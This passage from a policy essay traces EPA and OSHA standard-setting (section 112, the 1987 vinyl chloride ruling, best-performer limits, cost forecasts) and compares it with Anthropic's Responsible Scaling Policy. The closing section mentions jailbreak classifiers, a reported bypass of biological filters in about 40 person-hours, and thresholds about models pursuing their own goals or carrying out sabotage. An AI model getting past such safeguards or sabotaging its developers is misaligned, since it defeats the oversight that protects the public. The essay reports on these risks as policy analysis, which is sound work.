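The agency missed its deadlines for all of them. It issued the 1973 limits only after the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, won a court order. For vinyl chloride, it published the listing and the proposed limits on the same day and still finished four months late. In two decades it set standards for only seven substances (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*).

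### Did the consequences deter the EPA?

Graham blamed the way Congress had written section 112. Listing a substance committed the EPA to so much, and was so hard to reverse, that officials studied each one at great length before acting. The legal scholar John Dwyer made a similar argument in 1990 and called such laws "more symbolic than functional". Giovinazzo, who quotes him in the Harvard Environmental Law Review, defends overstated mandates as a way to stop agencies from delaying. Section 112 was a poor test of that defence, because the EPA could avoid the mandate by leaving a substance off the list.

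The agency's behaviour supports Graham in two cases. It delayed listing vinyl chloride from May 1974 to December 1975, and Graham cites the lawyer David Doniger, who attributes the delay to the EPA's wish to avoid the deadlines. In the 1980s it also named hazards without committing itself, by announcing that it *intended* to list them. GAO's *Status of EPA's Efforts To Regulate Chemical Substances as Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1985) explains that these notices were not binding and did not start the 180 days. The agency planned to decide formally only when its proposed limits were nearly ready.

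Between June and December 1985, the EPA issued such notices for nine substances, including chromium, cadmium and ethylene oxide. That was more than it had formally listed in the previous 14 years. The agency was hurrying partly because it had promised a House subcommittee that it would decide on 20 to 25 substances by the end of the year. But it chose to issue notices that did not oblige it to regulate, and none of the nine substances had a standard when Congress replaced the system in 1990.

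These cases are better evidence that the EPA was avoiding the deadlines than that it feared having to ban emissions. Graham called the deadlines "ludicrous". The agency needed at least two years to propose limits and another year to make them final, so it had a reason to delay listing even if the limits would be lenient.

Regulators were usually lenient. In 1973 the EPA decided against banning asbestos emissions, although it could not identify a safe amount. Instead, it restricted visible emissions and prescribed working practices. For vinyl chloride it required the best available control technology. The risk of a zero limit therefore came mainly from the courts, since a campaign group might persuade a judge to order one. According to Reed (1986), environmentalists offered to remove that risk by accepting standards based on the best available technology if the EPA listed many more substances,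 but their proposal was not adopted.

Several other explanations also fit part of the record:

- **Scientific review.** The EPA would not list a substance until its outside science board had approved a health assessment, which took about two years. By June 1983 it had started assessments for 19 of its 37 priority substances, and the board had approved two. GAO's *Delays in EPA's Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1983) adds that the board disagreed with the agency about how much data it needed, and that the EPA kept changing what an assessment had to cover.
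- **Politics.** The EPA listed nothing under Anne Gorsuch, who ran it from 1981 to 1983 under President Reagan. But under President Carter, whom environmental groups had expected to act, it listed three substances and finished no standards.
- **Doubtful hazards.** In 1977 Congress ordered the EPA to decide whether four kinds of pollutant, including cadmium and radionuclides, were hazardous. The agency concluded that cadmium was not dangerous at the levels found in outdoor air. It proposed limits for radionuclides under a court order, then withdrew them in 1984 because it thought the risk was too small.

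The slow scientific review is hard to separate from Graham's explanation. GAO found that the EPA wanted the best possible health case because of strong industry resistance, and industry had more reason to resist when a listing could lead to a ban. In 1971 the agency had listed its first three pollutants within three months of the Act, on much simpler evidence. The EPA helped fund Graham's study, which largely clears its staff of bad motives, but GAO's findings support him on the deadlines. Officials who must act once they name a hazard have a reason not to name it, and critics see the same incentive in AI capability thresholds. There is good evidence of that incentive under section 112, but the incentive cannot explain the whole delay.

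### The 1987 vinyl chloride decision

To settle a lawsuit over its 1976 vinyl chloride limits, the EPA proposed stricter ones in 1977, along with a long-term goal of zero emissions. It withdrew the proposal in 1985, saying no control had been shown to cut emissions consistently and significantly below the existing limits. The Natural Resources Defense Council, another campaign group, argued that the limit for a carcinogen with no safe dose had to be zero. The EPA argued that it could set the limit at the lowest level achievable with the best available technology if the cost of going further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

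Judge Robert Bork, writing for all 11 judges who heard *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), rejected both positions. He noted that Congress had considered a ban and dropped it, and that Congress would hardly have shut down whole industries without discussing it. He also relied on the Supreme Court's statement in the Benzene case that "safe" does not mean free of risk.

But the EPA could not start from technology either. At the hearing, a judge asked its lawyer about a carcinogen known to cause harm at 100 ppm. The lawyer said the agency could set a limit of 99 ppm if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much. Bork concluded that the EPA had substituted feasibility for health.

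He required the agency to work in two steps. It first had to decide what level was safe, meaning that the remaining risk was acceptable, without considering cost or technology. If no level was acceptable, the limit had to be zero. The agency could then set the limit below the safe level to provide an ample margin, and it could consider feasibility only at this second step.

Suppose the EPA decides that 10 ppm of some pollutant is safe. If factories can reach 4 ppm, the EPA may set the limit at 4. If they can reach only 15, the limit still cannot exceed 10, and factories that cannot meet it must close or find better controls. The court thus allowed the EPA to use feasibility only to make a limit stricter than the safe level.

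The decision also allows a rough test of Graham's explanation. After 1987 the EPA knew that listing a carcinogen did not automatically require a zero limit, yet it set standards for no new pollutants before 1990. But three years was a short time, and the agency still had to decide how much cancer risk was acceptable. Benzene was the first carcinogen it regulated after the decision (Travis 1988). In its final benzene rule of 1989, the EPA treated a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person as the usual upper limit of acceptable risk.

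### Copying the best 12 percent

In 1990 Congress took most listing decisions away from the EPA. It wrote a list of 189 substances into the law and gave the agency ten years to regulate them. Peach, a GAO official, told a congressional subcommittee that this was a more than twentyfold increase in the number of substances. The EPA no longer had to prove that each substance was hazardous before acting.

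The agency had to divide industry into categories, such as oil refineries or cement works, and set standards for the major sources in each. Under section 112, as published on the US government's govinfo site, a major source is a site that can emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant, or 25 tons of several combined.

The new law based limits on what the best performers achieved. For a category with at least 30 existing sources, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of those for which the EPA has data. For a smaller category, the agency averages the best five. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar source. The EPA cannot weaken these minimums on the grounds of cost.

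Suppose a category has 50 plants that all make the same amount of product, and the cleanest 12 percent, or six plants, emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 tons of a pollutant a year. Existing plants may emit no more than the average of those six, which is 4 tons. (In practice the EPA also allows for normal variation in emissions, which can raise the limit.) Two of the six cleanest plants exceed this limit because it is an average. A new plant may emit only 2 tons.

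If the other 44 plants emit 20 tons each, the whole category emits 904 tons. Bringing every plant above the limit down to 4 tons reduces the total to 196 tons, a cut of 78%. This requires no new invention, because four plants already met the limit. Existing plants normally get up to three years to comply, so a good control can spread through a whole industry quickly once the EPA issues the standard.

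The same calculation achieves nothing if no plant has a good control. If all 50 plants emitted 20 tons, the minimum would be 20 tons. A best-performer standard spreads the controls that leading firms already use, but does not by itself create better ones. It also gives those firms little reason to improve further, except to sell their methods or put competitors at a disadvantage.

Congress therefore told the EPA to go beyond the minimum and require the greatest reduction it judges achievable, taking cost and energy use into account. If the EPA found that all 50 plants could afford a filter that cut their emissions to 3 tons, it could set the limit at 3. This part of the law works like a feasibility-limited standard, except that the EPA cannot set a limit looser than the level the best performers have already reached.

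Finally, the EPA must examine the residual risk under each standard within eight years. If the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million, the agency must consider whether an ample margin of safety requires stricter limits. It must also review the technology at least every eight years, so plants may have to adopt better controls invented in the meantime.

The residual-risk step was a compromise. In *Coke Oven Emissions*, Graham and Holtgrave compared three proposals before Congress, all of which required the best achievable controls first. President George H. W. Bush wanted the EPA to decide afterwards whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, while the House and Senate bills would eventually have imposed strict numerical limits. The final law kept a numerical risk level, but used it to trigger a review rather than as a fixed limit.

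### More standards, but late ones

The new system produced far more regulation than the old one. The EPA's first list of industrial categories, published in 1992, had 174 entries, and by the mid-2000s the agency had issued standards for nearly all of them. EPA's *Highlights from the Clean Air Act 40th Anniversary* says that the rules issued since 1990 were expected to cut toxic emissions from industry by 1.7 million tons a year, many times the reduction of the previous 20 years. That forecast adds together substances that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The agency also reports that benzene in outdoor air fell by 55% between 1994 and 2007, but cleaner cars and petrol contributed to the drop.

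Most of the work was late. In 1991 EPA officials called the timetable ambitious but achievable (GAO 1991), although it required standards for at least 40 categories within two years. By February 2000 the agency had missed 198 of the 247 deadlines that had come due under all of the 1990 amendments, which covered much more than toxic pollutants. In *Air Pollution*, GAO expected it to miss another 62 related to standards for hazardous pollutants. Officials partly blamed longer consultation with industry and others. In 2002 the campaign group Earthjustice complained in *EPA Violates Clean Air Act* that more than 80 categories still had no standards. The agency did not deny missing deadlines in a lawsuit that Judge Friedman decided in 2006.

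After Congress removed both the decision to list and the threat of an immediate ban, the EPA regulated many more substances, which supports Graham's explanation for the earlier failure. But the agency still could not keep to the timetable, which suggests that limited staff, difficult technical work and long consultations would have slowed it under the old system too.

The 1990 law had postponed the question of how much danger is acceptable, and the reviews of residual risk reopened it. Many reviews were years late, and campaigners often had to sue to get them. In 2006 the EPA decided not to tighten its standard for a large group of chemical plants, although it estimated that the most exposed people might face a lifetime cancer risk of up to 100 in a million. Environmental groups argued that the law required the agency to bring the risk below one in a million. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2008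 that the EPA had to examine risks above that level but did not have to reduce them to it.

The EPA tightened the standard in 2024, after concluding that ethylene oxide was much more carcinogenic than it had thought. In July 2025 President Trump exempted some chemical plants from the new requirements for two years. The law allows the president to do this only if the necessary technology is not available and the exemption serves national security. The agency had found the controls feasible when it issued the rule, but the president could make his own finding without the kind of independent study that Congress had required for carmakers in 1970.

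## Who judges what is feasible, and when firms invest

President Trump and the EPA disagreed about what chemical plants could achieve, but neither runs one. The people who know best what a plant can achieve work for its owner, who usually gains if the regulator underestimates what the plant can do.

Suppose a plant emits 100 units of a pollutant a year and its engineers know how to cut that to 10, but the owner tells the regulator that 20 is the practical minimum. Under a feasibility-limited standard, a regulator who can't disprove the claim sets the limit at 20. The owner could at most get a year's delay by making the same claim under the 1970 car standards, and the claim wouldn't affect the limit at all under a purely harm-based standard. The owner can also avoid a stricter feasibility-limited standard without lying, because if it never pays anyone to look for a better control, its engineers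 can truthfully report that they know of none.

OSHA had this problem with its cotton dust rule, when the textile industry did not release detailed cost data. Justice Stewart would have struck the rule down because OSHA never had a cost estimate for the standard it chose. The Environmental Law Reporter argued that he was asking too much, because agencies collect data on a proposal and then change it, and even the best forecasts of what OSHA's rules would cost were likely to be "grossly inaccurate".

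### Forecasts and actual costs

If companies routinely exaggerate costs and regulators rely on their data, official cost forecasts should turn out too high. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' forecasts for 28 rules with later studies of what the rules had cost. The regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three.

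Much of that gap has causes other than exaggeration, such as noncompliance. If an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in total, and half of them ignore the rule, the total comes to $10 million even though the forecast for each plant was right. OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens cost far less than forecast mainly because companies did not fully comply. EPA and OSHA forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were often accurate, and the errors were about as likely to be too low as too high.

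A more detailed 1999 version of the study by Harrington and colleagues covered 25 rules and counted a forecast as accurate if it came within about 25% of the actual cost. The EPA's forecasts of unit cost were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. OSHA's were too high for three, too low for two and accurate for three. The agencies underestimated the total cost of two fairly small rules, an EPA ban on the pesticide aldicarb and an OSHA standard for powered platforms. For a vehicle inspection programme, the EPA slightly underestimated the cost of repairs and greatly overestimated how much they would reduce emissions, so each ton of pollution removed cost more than expected. The sample includes the OSHA comparisons that the Office of Technology Assessment had collected, so the two studies share some cases.

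Where regulators did overestimate unit costs, unexpected inventions were often the reason, so an honest forecast can still be too high. Forecasters assumed that scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from power plant exhaust, would catch 80% to 85% of it, but they typically caught about 95%. In 1986, when the government estimated the cost of phasing out coolants that damage the ozone layer, nobody could commercially produce the substitute that most new American cars' air conditioners used by the early 1990s. Delay can also make a forecast look wrong. Companies searched for substitutes during the two years it took to write the coolant rule, and an immediate ban might have cost closer to the forecast.

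The way forecasts changed while agencies were writing the rules is better evidence of industry influence. The 1999 paper describes a study of the EPA's 1970s limits on water pollution. Companies sent most of the comments and nearly all the specific ones about cost and achievable reductions. Between the first draft and the final rule, the limits became looser and the cost estimates higher. Companies may have been correcting mistakes, but they had little reason to correct a cost estimate that was already too high.

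Harrington and colleagues tested only regulators' forecasts. In an earlier study, from 1980, the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett examined both the EPA's and industries' forecasts of capital spending. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% below to 156% above what industries later reported, and the industries' own overestimates were somewhat larger. The data lumped whole sectors together, so this is weak evidence that companies exaggerated more than the government did.

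Later surveys have also mostly found overestimates, but a common way of averaging the results exaggerates the pattern. If one rule costs half its forecast and another costs double, the ratios of forecast to actual cost are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. That looks like a bias toward overestimation, even though the two errors are equal and opposite. There is also little detailed evidence. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 significant EPA rules. Most described how companies had complied, but only some offered evidence on parts of the cost per unit.

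### Carmakers' warnings and the 1969 antitrust case

In the early 1970s, carmakers warned of shutdowns as well as high costs. The Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects industry predictions of disaster, quotes several of these warnings on its page *Clean Air Act of 1970*. In 1970 the carmakers' trade association told senators that manufacturers could not meet the bill's limits and would have to shut down. Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, called the bill "a threat to the entire American economy". Earnest Starkman, a GM vice president, later testified that putting catalytic converters on all its 1975 models could conceivably stop the company's entire production.

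About four in five new cars in the 1975 model year had a catalyst, and production continued. This was only a partial test of the warnings, because Congress and the EPA had postponed the limits that the trade association called impossible, and Starkman's warning covered every car, including those that ended up without a catalyst. The people who run the site also have no incentive to collect warnings that came true, so its list can't show how often companies exaggerate.

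The Department of Justice's antitrust suit of January 1969 alleged that since the 1950s GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association had agreed not to compete in developing emission controls, to share their patents, and to install new devices only on dates they set together. The companies settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations never went to trial.

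A carmaker that says a limit is impossible risks being proved wrong by a rival that meets it, as Honda did with the 1975 limits. An agreement of this kind would have removed that risk, because all the carmakers would have promised to wait.

### A model of the decision to invest

Companies can end up waiting for one another even without an agreement. Suppose a carmaker must invest *C* = $100 million to meet a new limit. If it doesn't invest and the government enforces the limit, it can't sell its cars and loses *L* = $400 million in profit. Call the chance of enforcement *p*. Waiting then costs the company *pL* on average, so it should invest if

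*pL* > *C*

With these numbers, it invests if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 25%.

That chance depends on what its rivals do. If no company can comply, the government will probably back down, so *p* might be, say, 10%. If a rival complies, the government can enforce the limit and people can still buy cars, so *p* might rise to 60%.

| | Chance of enforcement | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of investing | Cheaper choice |
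|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival complies | 10% | $40 million | $100 million | Wait |
| A rival complies | 60% | $240 million | $100 million | Invest |

Both situations can sustain themselves. When every company waits, enforcement stays unlikely, so waiting remains sensible. When companies start to comply, enforcement becomes a real threat and the rest have to catch up. The law and the technology are the same in both cases, and only the companies' expectations differ. If a carmaker puts the chance that a rival will comply at *q*, the chance of enforcement is 0.1 + 0.5*q*, and the carmaker should invest once *q* passes 30%.

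A company might still move first to take customers from rivals whose cars the government keeps off the market. Moving first costs $100 million, removes an expected loss of $40 million, and has a 60% chance of bringing in extra profit *G* from those customers. It pays only if *G* is more than $100 million. If rivals can copy the invention before the deadline, *G* shrinks towards zero and every company goes back to waiting. Sharing patents would have the same effect, which is why that part of the 1969 complaint matters.

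In the model, a smaller penalty can also work better than a larger one. Suppose the law replaced the sales ban with a fine of $150 million, and the government was 90% likely to collect it even if the whole industry failed. The expected loss from waiting would be $135 million, and every company would invest regardless of what its rivals did. A ban that would cost each company $400 million but has only a 10% chance of being used gives companies less reason to invest, because the expected loss is $40 million.

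These figures are invented, and nobody knows how likely the carmakers of the 1970s thought enforcement was. Chrysler seems to have been reluctant to invest because it doubted the EPA, and that fits the model, as does some evidence from power plants. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that regulation stimulated invention in sulfur dioxide controls more than public research spending did, and that even the expectation of regulation stimulated it. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, a theoretical paper, argues that in some circumstances a government does best when regulation is possible but not certain.

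### When a company wants a stricter limit

In *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Puller (2006) built a more formal model without uncertainty about enforcement. A regulator announces a standard, and companies decide how much to invest in making compliance cheaper. The regulator then sees what they invented and resets the standard to whatever is now best for society. Finally, the companies compete for customers.

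Companies in Puller's model know that if they invent successfully, the regulator will tighten the limit. A tighter limit raises their own costs, which gives them a reason to invent less. Economists call this the ratchet effect. But a tighter limit also raises their rivals' costs, and may raise them more, which gives companies a reason to invent more. A monopolist has no rivals, so only the ratchet effect applies. Puller compared a monopoly with a market of two companies, and a regulator who can revise the standard with one who has to stick to it.

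| Market | Can the regulator revise the standard? | Required cut in pollution per unit of output | Innovation (the model's own units) | Share of possible gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | No | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopoly | Yes | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two companies | No | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two companies | Yes | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

If the regulator can revise the standard, a monopolist invents nothing and gets a weaker limit. Two competitors invent almost as much as they would under a fixed standard, because each fears that the other will use an invention against it. If companies agree to hold back together, they behave more like the monopolist. Copying also discourages innovation, and both companies stopped innovating when 80% or more of each one's technology leaked to the other.

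Puller also varied how expensive compliance was for one of the two companies. When its costs were moderately higher than its rival's, the rival innovated more under a regulator who could revise the standard than under one who couldn't, because it could drive the higher-cost company out of the market. So a regulator who can't commit to a standard doesn't always get less innovation. Puller warned that these results depend on the numbers and equations he chose.

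His real examples are easier to trust than the exact figures. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules, which irritated its competitor Maytag. In 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulators that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with patents Unocal had quietly applied for. Courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed them.

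*For Safety or Profit?* (2019) finds a similar pattern in American health and safety standards, where companies used scientific information to obtain stricter rules on their own products. A regulator can therefore learn what is feasible from a company that would profit from a strict limit. That company is no more neutral than those asking for delay, and Unocal left out the fact that mattered most to its rivals. But if companies have opposing interests, at least one has a reason to disclose information that the others withhold.

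### Should feasibility set the limit at all?

Some critics don't want regulators to judge feasibility at all. The best-known critique is *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985), by the law professors Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart. They argued that rules based on the best available technology waste money by demanding similar controls from plants with very different costs, and give companies little reason to invent anything better. They preferred a cap on total pollution, with permits that companies could trade. A plant that can cut its emissions cheaply can then profit by selling its spare permits, and the regulator doesn't need to know its costs.

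Wendy Wagner (2000), another law professor, defended the existing approach in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*. She argued that agencies could write such rules without first working out how much harm each pollutant caused, and then enforce them fairly easily. The EPA's record supports her, since the agency regulated far more hazardous air pollutants once Congress told it to base its standards on the best performers.

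The cost studies give some support to Ackerman and Stewart. Regulators consistently overestimated the unit costs of rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which suggests companies found savings the regulators had not predicted. But the 1999 version of the study had only eight such rules, and its authors acknowledged that economists like to study them, which may have skewed the sample. Permits also leave the regulator to choose the emissions cap, and trading shows what it costs to meet that cap only after it is set.

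Masur and Posner objected to the feasibility principle itself, arguing that it produced both under- and overregulation and had no moral theory to justify it. Waisman (2016) notes that defenders had variously appealed to fairness, John Rawls's social contract theory and people's welfare, and that this lack of agreement left the principle open to attack.

Driesen defended feasibility limits in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005) and developed the argument in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011), his reply to Masur and Posner. He thinks it matters how costs are distributed. Suppose preventing one painful death from cancer costs television makers $10 million. If they spread the cost over a million sets sold in a year, each buyer pays $10 more and hardly notices. If the same cost closes factories and puts 10,000 people out of work, it seriously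 harms each of them. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would count the cost as $10 million in both cases. Driesen would require the protection in the first case but let regulators decline to require it in the second.

Masur and Posner also raised practical objections. For example, an agency can change the result by redefining the industry, because a few closures may look widespread in a narrowly defined industry but trivial in a broader one. Driesen answers that cost-benefit analysis has the same weakness. A court put the cost of an EPA asbestos ban at roughly $2 million to $4 million per life saved for the whole industry, but at $43 million to $76 million for asbestos pipe alone.

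He makes a stronger point with OSHA's rule on hexavalent chromium. OSHA expected a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre to cost $552 million to $570 million a year and to bring benefits of $53 million to $1,382 million. Depending on which end of the range is right, the limit would produce a net loss of about $500 million a year or a net gain of about $800 million. For five of the six limits that OSHA considered, the costs fell inside the range of possible benefits. Feasibility analysis did produce a limit, 5 micrograms, because OSHA had concluded that anything stricter would destroy at least one industry. The Harvard Law Review note on OSHA attributes the choice to technological limits instead, so OSHA's reason for choosing 5 micrograms is not entirely clear.

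Masur and Posner also complained that feasibility analysis makes regulators choose between existing controls and an outright ban, and does little to encourage new controls. The vinyl chloride limit is an exception, though courts make such rules hard to defend. Driesen replies that cost-benefit analysis would make this problem worse, because an agency would have to estimate the precise cost of a device still being developed. Under the feasibility test, the agency needs only good reason to think that the device will work and won't bankrupt the industry.

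His answer is weaker on underregulation. He concedes that a feasible limit may allow serious harm to continue when a stricter limit would close many plants, and suggests that regulators can often compensate by being stricter with other industries that can afford it. That works for pollution that mixes in the air over a city, but it doesn't protect a worker who breathes chromium inside one factory.

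## How Anthropic's policy moved toward achievable safeguards

Driesen and his critics argued about limits that a government sets for an industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has faced a similar choice about limits it sets for itself. In September 2023 it became the first AI developer to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. For more than two years it promised to hold back any model whose risks it could not reduce to an acceptable level. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a list of safeguards it plans to provide regardless of what its rivals do, and a separate list of stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry.

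### The promise to pause

The first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one before. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to move up a level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the new safeguards in place in time. In the second version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels".

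That was a harm-based standard, because the required protection depended on the danger, not on what Anthropic knew how to build. It could force technology, since Anthropic would have to invent any missing safeguard or stop. But the deadline was a capability threshold instead of a date, so Anthropic could put it off by developing models more slowly. Carmakers in 1970 faced the 1975 limits however fast they worked. Anthropic could also rewrite its policy, while carmakers needed an act of Congress to change the limits.

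The policy had an escape clause from the start. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version made the clause much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The clause resembled the suspension in the Clean Air Act, but it had no time limit, and Anthropic itself would decide whether the conditions held.

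Anthropic also made smaller changes, and its motives for some of them are hard to judge from outside. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's restrictions, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to it. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, gives a different reason for not aiming higher in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks protecting models against skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be sound, but only the first would justify the change under a harm-based standard.

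### What the old policy achieved

Anthropic (2026) concluded in its announcement of version 3.0 that the earlier policy had led it to develop stronger safeguards. The main example is a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. They help stop jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and made sure partners selling access to Claude ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, and some had their own views about what was dangerous.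 A public goal backed by leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is confident that the policy was decisive, but less sure that the result was worth the effort.

This is the company's own account, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without the policy. But Karnofsky was arguing for a new policy at the time, so he had little reason to exaggerate how well the old one had worked.

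The strength of the classifiers is also in dispute. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented under Karnofsky's post that about ten hours of effort would get a forbidden answer out of any model, which would barely delay anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. But his example was a jailbreak involving a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 protections did not then cover. One of the people behind that jailbreak replied that they had later got past the biological filters too, in about 40 person-hours, and had reported the flaw, which has since been fixed. Another commenter pointed out that an attacker who has to try many prompts is easier to catch. The policy produced a real safeguard, but perhaps only a modest obstacle to a determined group.

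Its effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that such projects drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

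Karnofsky concludes that a policy works best when it sets "an ambitious but achievable target". Yet he explains that Anthropic based its old goals, including the jailbreak target, on abstract ideas about what would make the risk low, not on what it could achieve. The jailbreak target turned out to be achievable. OSHA's vinyl chloride limit also proved achievable, though the agency's own consultant had thought plants could not meet it. If Anthropic had asked its staff in 2023 what they could achieve, it might have set a lower target. But the same method also produced the requirements for later levels, which Karnofsky thinks were nowhere near achievable.

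### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic mainly argues that no company can keep the world safe from AI by itself. If Anthropic paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

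The argument assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers, which the company has an obvious interest in believing. But there is a real difference from car exhaust. A carmaker that met the exhaust limit made it easier for the government to enforce it against the others, whereas no regulator could use Anthropic's own policy to keep a rival's model off the market, even if Anthropic met it. Karnofsky expects some companies not far behind the leaders to treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

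The second reason is that the later safeguards looked too hard to achieve. Anthropic cites a report in which the research institute RAND grades the security of model weights. The highest grade, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND called it "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND's remark about SL5 doesn't show that SL4, one step lower, is impossible. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry. Williams and Freund say that SL4 corresponds to the ASL-4 security standard in the old policy and would protect against theft by state-level attackers.

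On both security and jailbreaks, Karnofsky says people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at the higher thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing within two years. He sees no plausible way to achieve that protection in time without pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be similar.

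In OSHA's terms, RAND's statement about SL5 concerns technological feasibility, while Karnofsky's claim also concerns economic feasibility. He does not rule out protection against states, but thinks Anthropic would lose its place in the race by providing it. OSHA would ask whether the whole industry could bear the cost, because its limits apply to every firm. A safeguard that would ruin one company acting alone might be affordable if its competitors had to provide it too. So Anthropic can recommend a safeguard for the whole industry and still decline to promise it on its own.

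### Pressure not to cross a threshold

The third reason concerns how Anthropic judged its own models. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it announced that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. EPA officials had a similar reason not to list air pollutants when listing one started a strict timetable.

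One threshold in Anthropic's policy, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

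Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one for AI research. The sabotage report covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic was simply avoiding work. But much depended on a judgement that the company made about itself and found hard to make.

Biology posed a similar problem. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act. By early 2026, American politics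 had also shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

### Anthropic's plan and its advice to the industry

The current policy has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every leading developer should do. For the industry, it mostly recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that a particular catastrophe has not become much more likely, and it leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

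| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry | Does Anthropic expect to meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Show that individuals and small groups are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, without a guarantee |
| A model can replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Show the same for well-funded groups, probably with security near SL4 | It makes no prediction |
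| A model has enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage | Report on its abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Models can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Finish ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and test the models' behaviour | Show that states, the company's own staff and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe, probably with security near SL4 | It expects to lead the industry but guarantees no level of safety |

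The industry recommendations are harm-based, but they have no deadline and bind nobody, including Anthropic. So unlike the 1970 car standards, they do not force technology, though Anthropic promises to use them to guide its research and lobbying.

Anthropic's own plan is closer to a feasibility-limited standard, though it demands less than OSHA's law would. For known weapons, Anthropic promises at least the protection it already has, a minimum it could meet on the day it wrote the plan. OSHA must choose the most protective limit that an industry can achieve. Karnofsky also wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain" and objects to large business costs for modest gains in safety, but OSHA cannot reject an affordable limit on those grounds.

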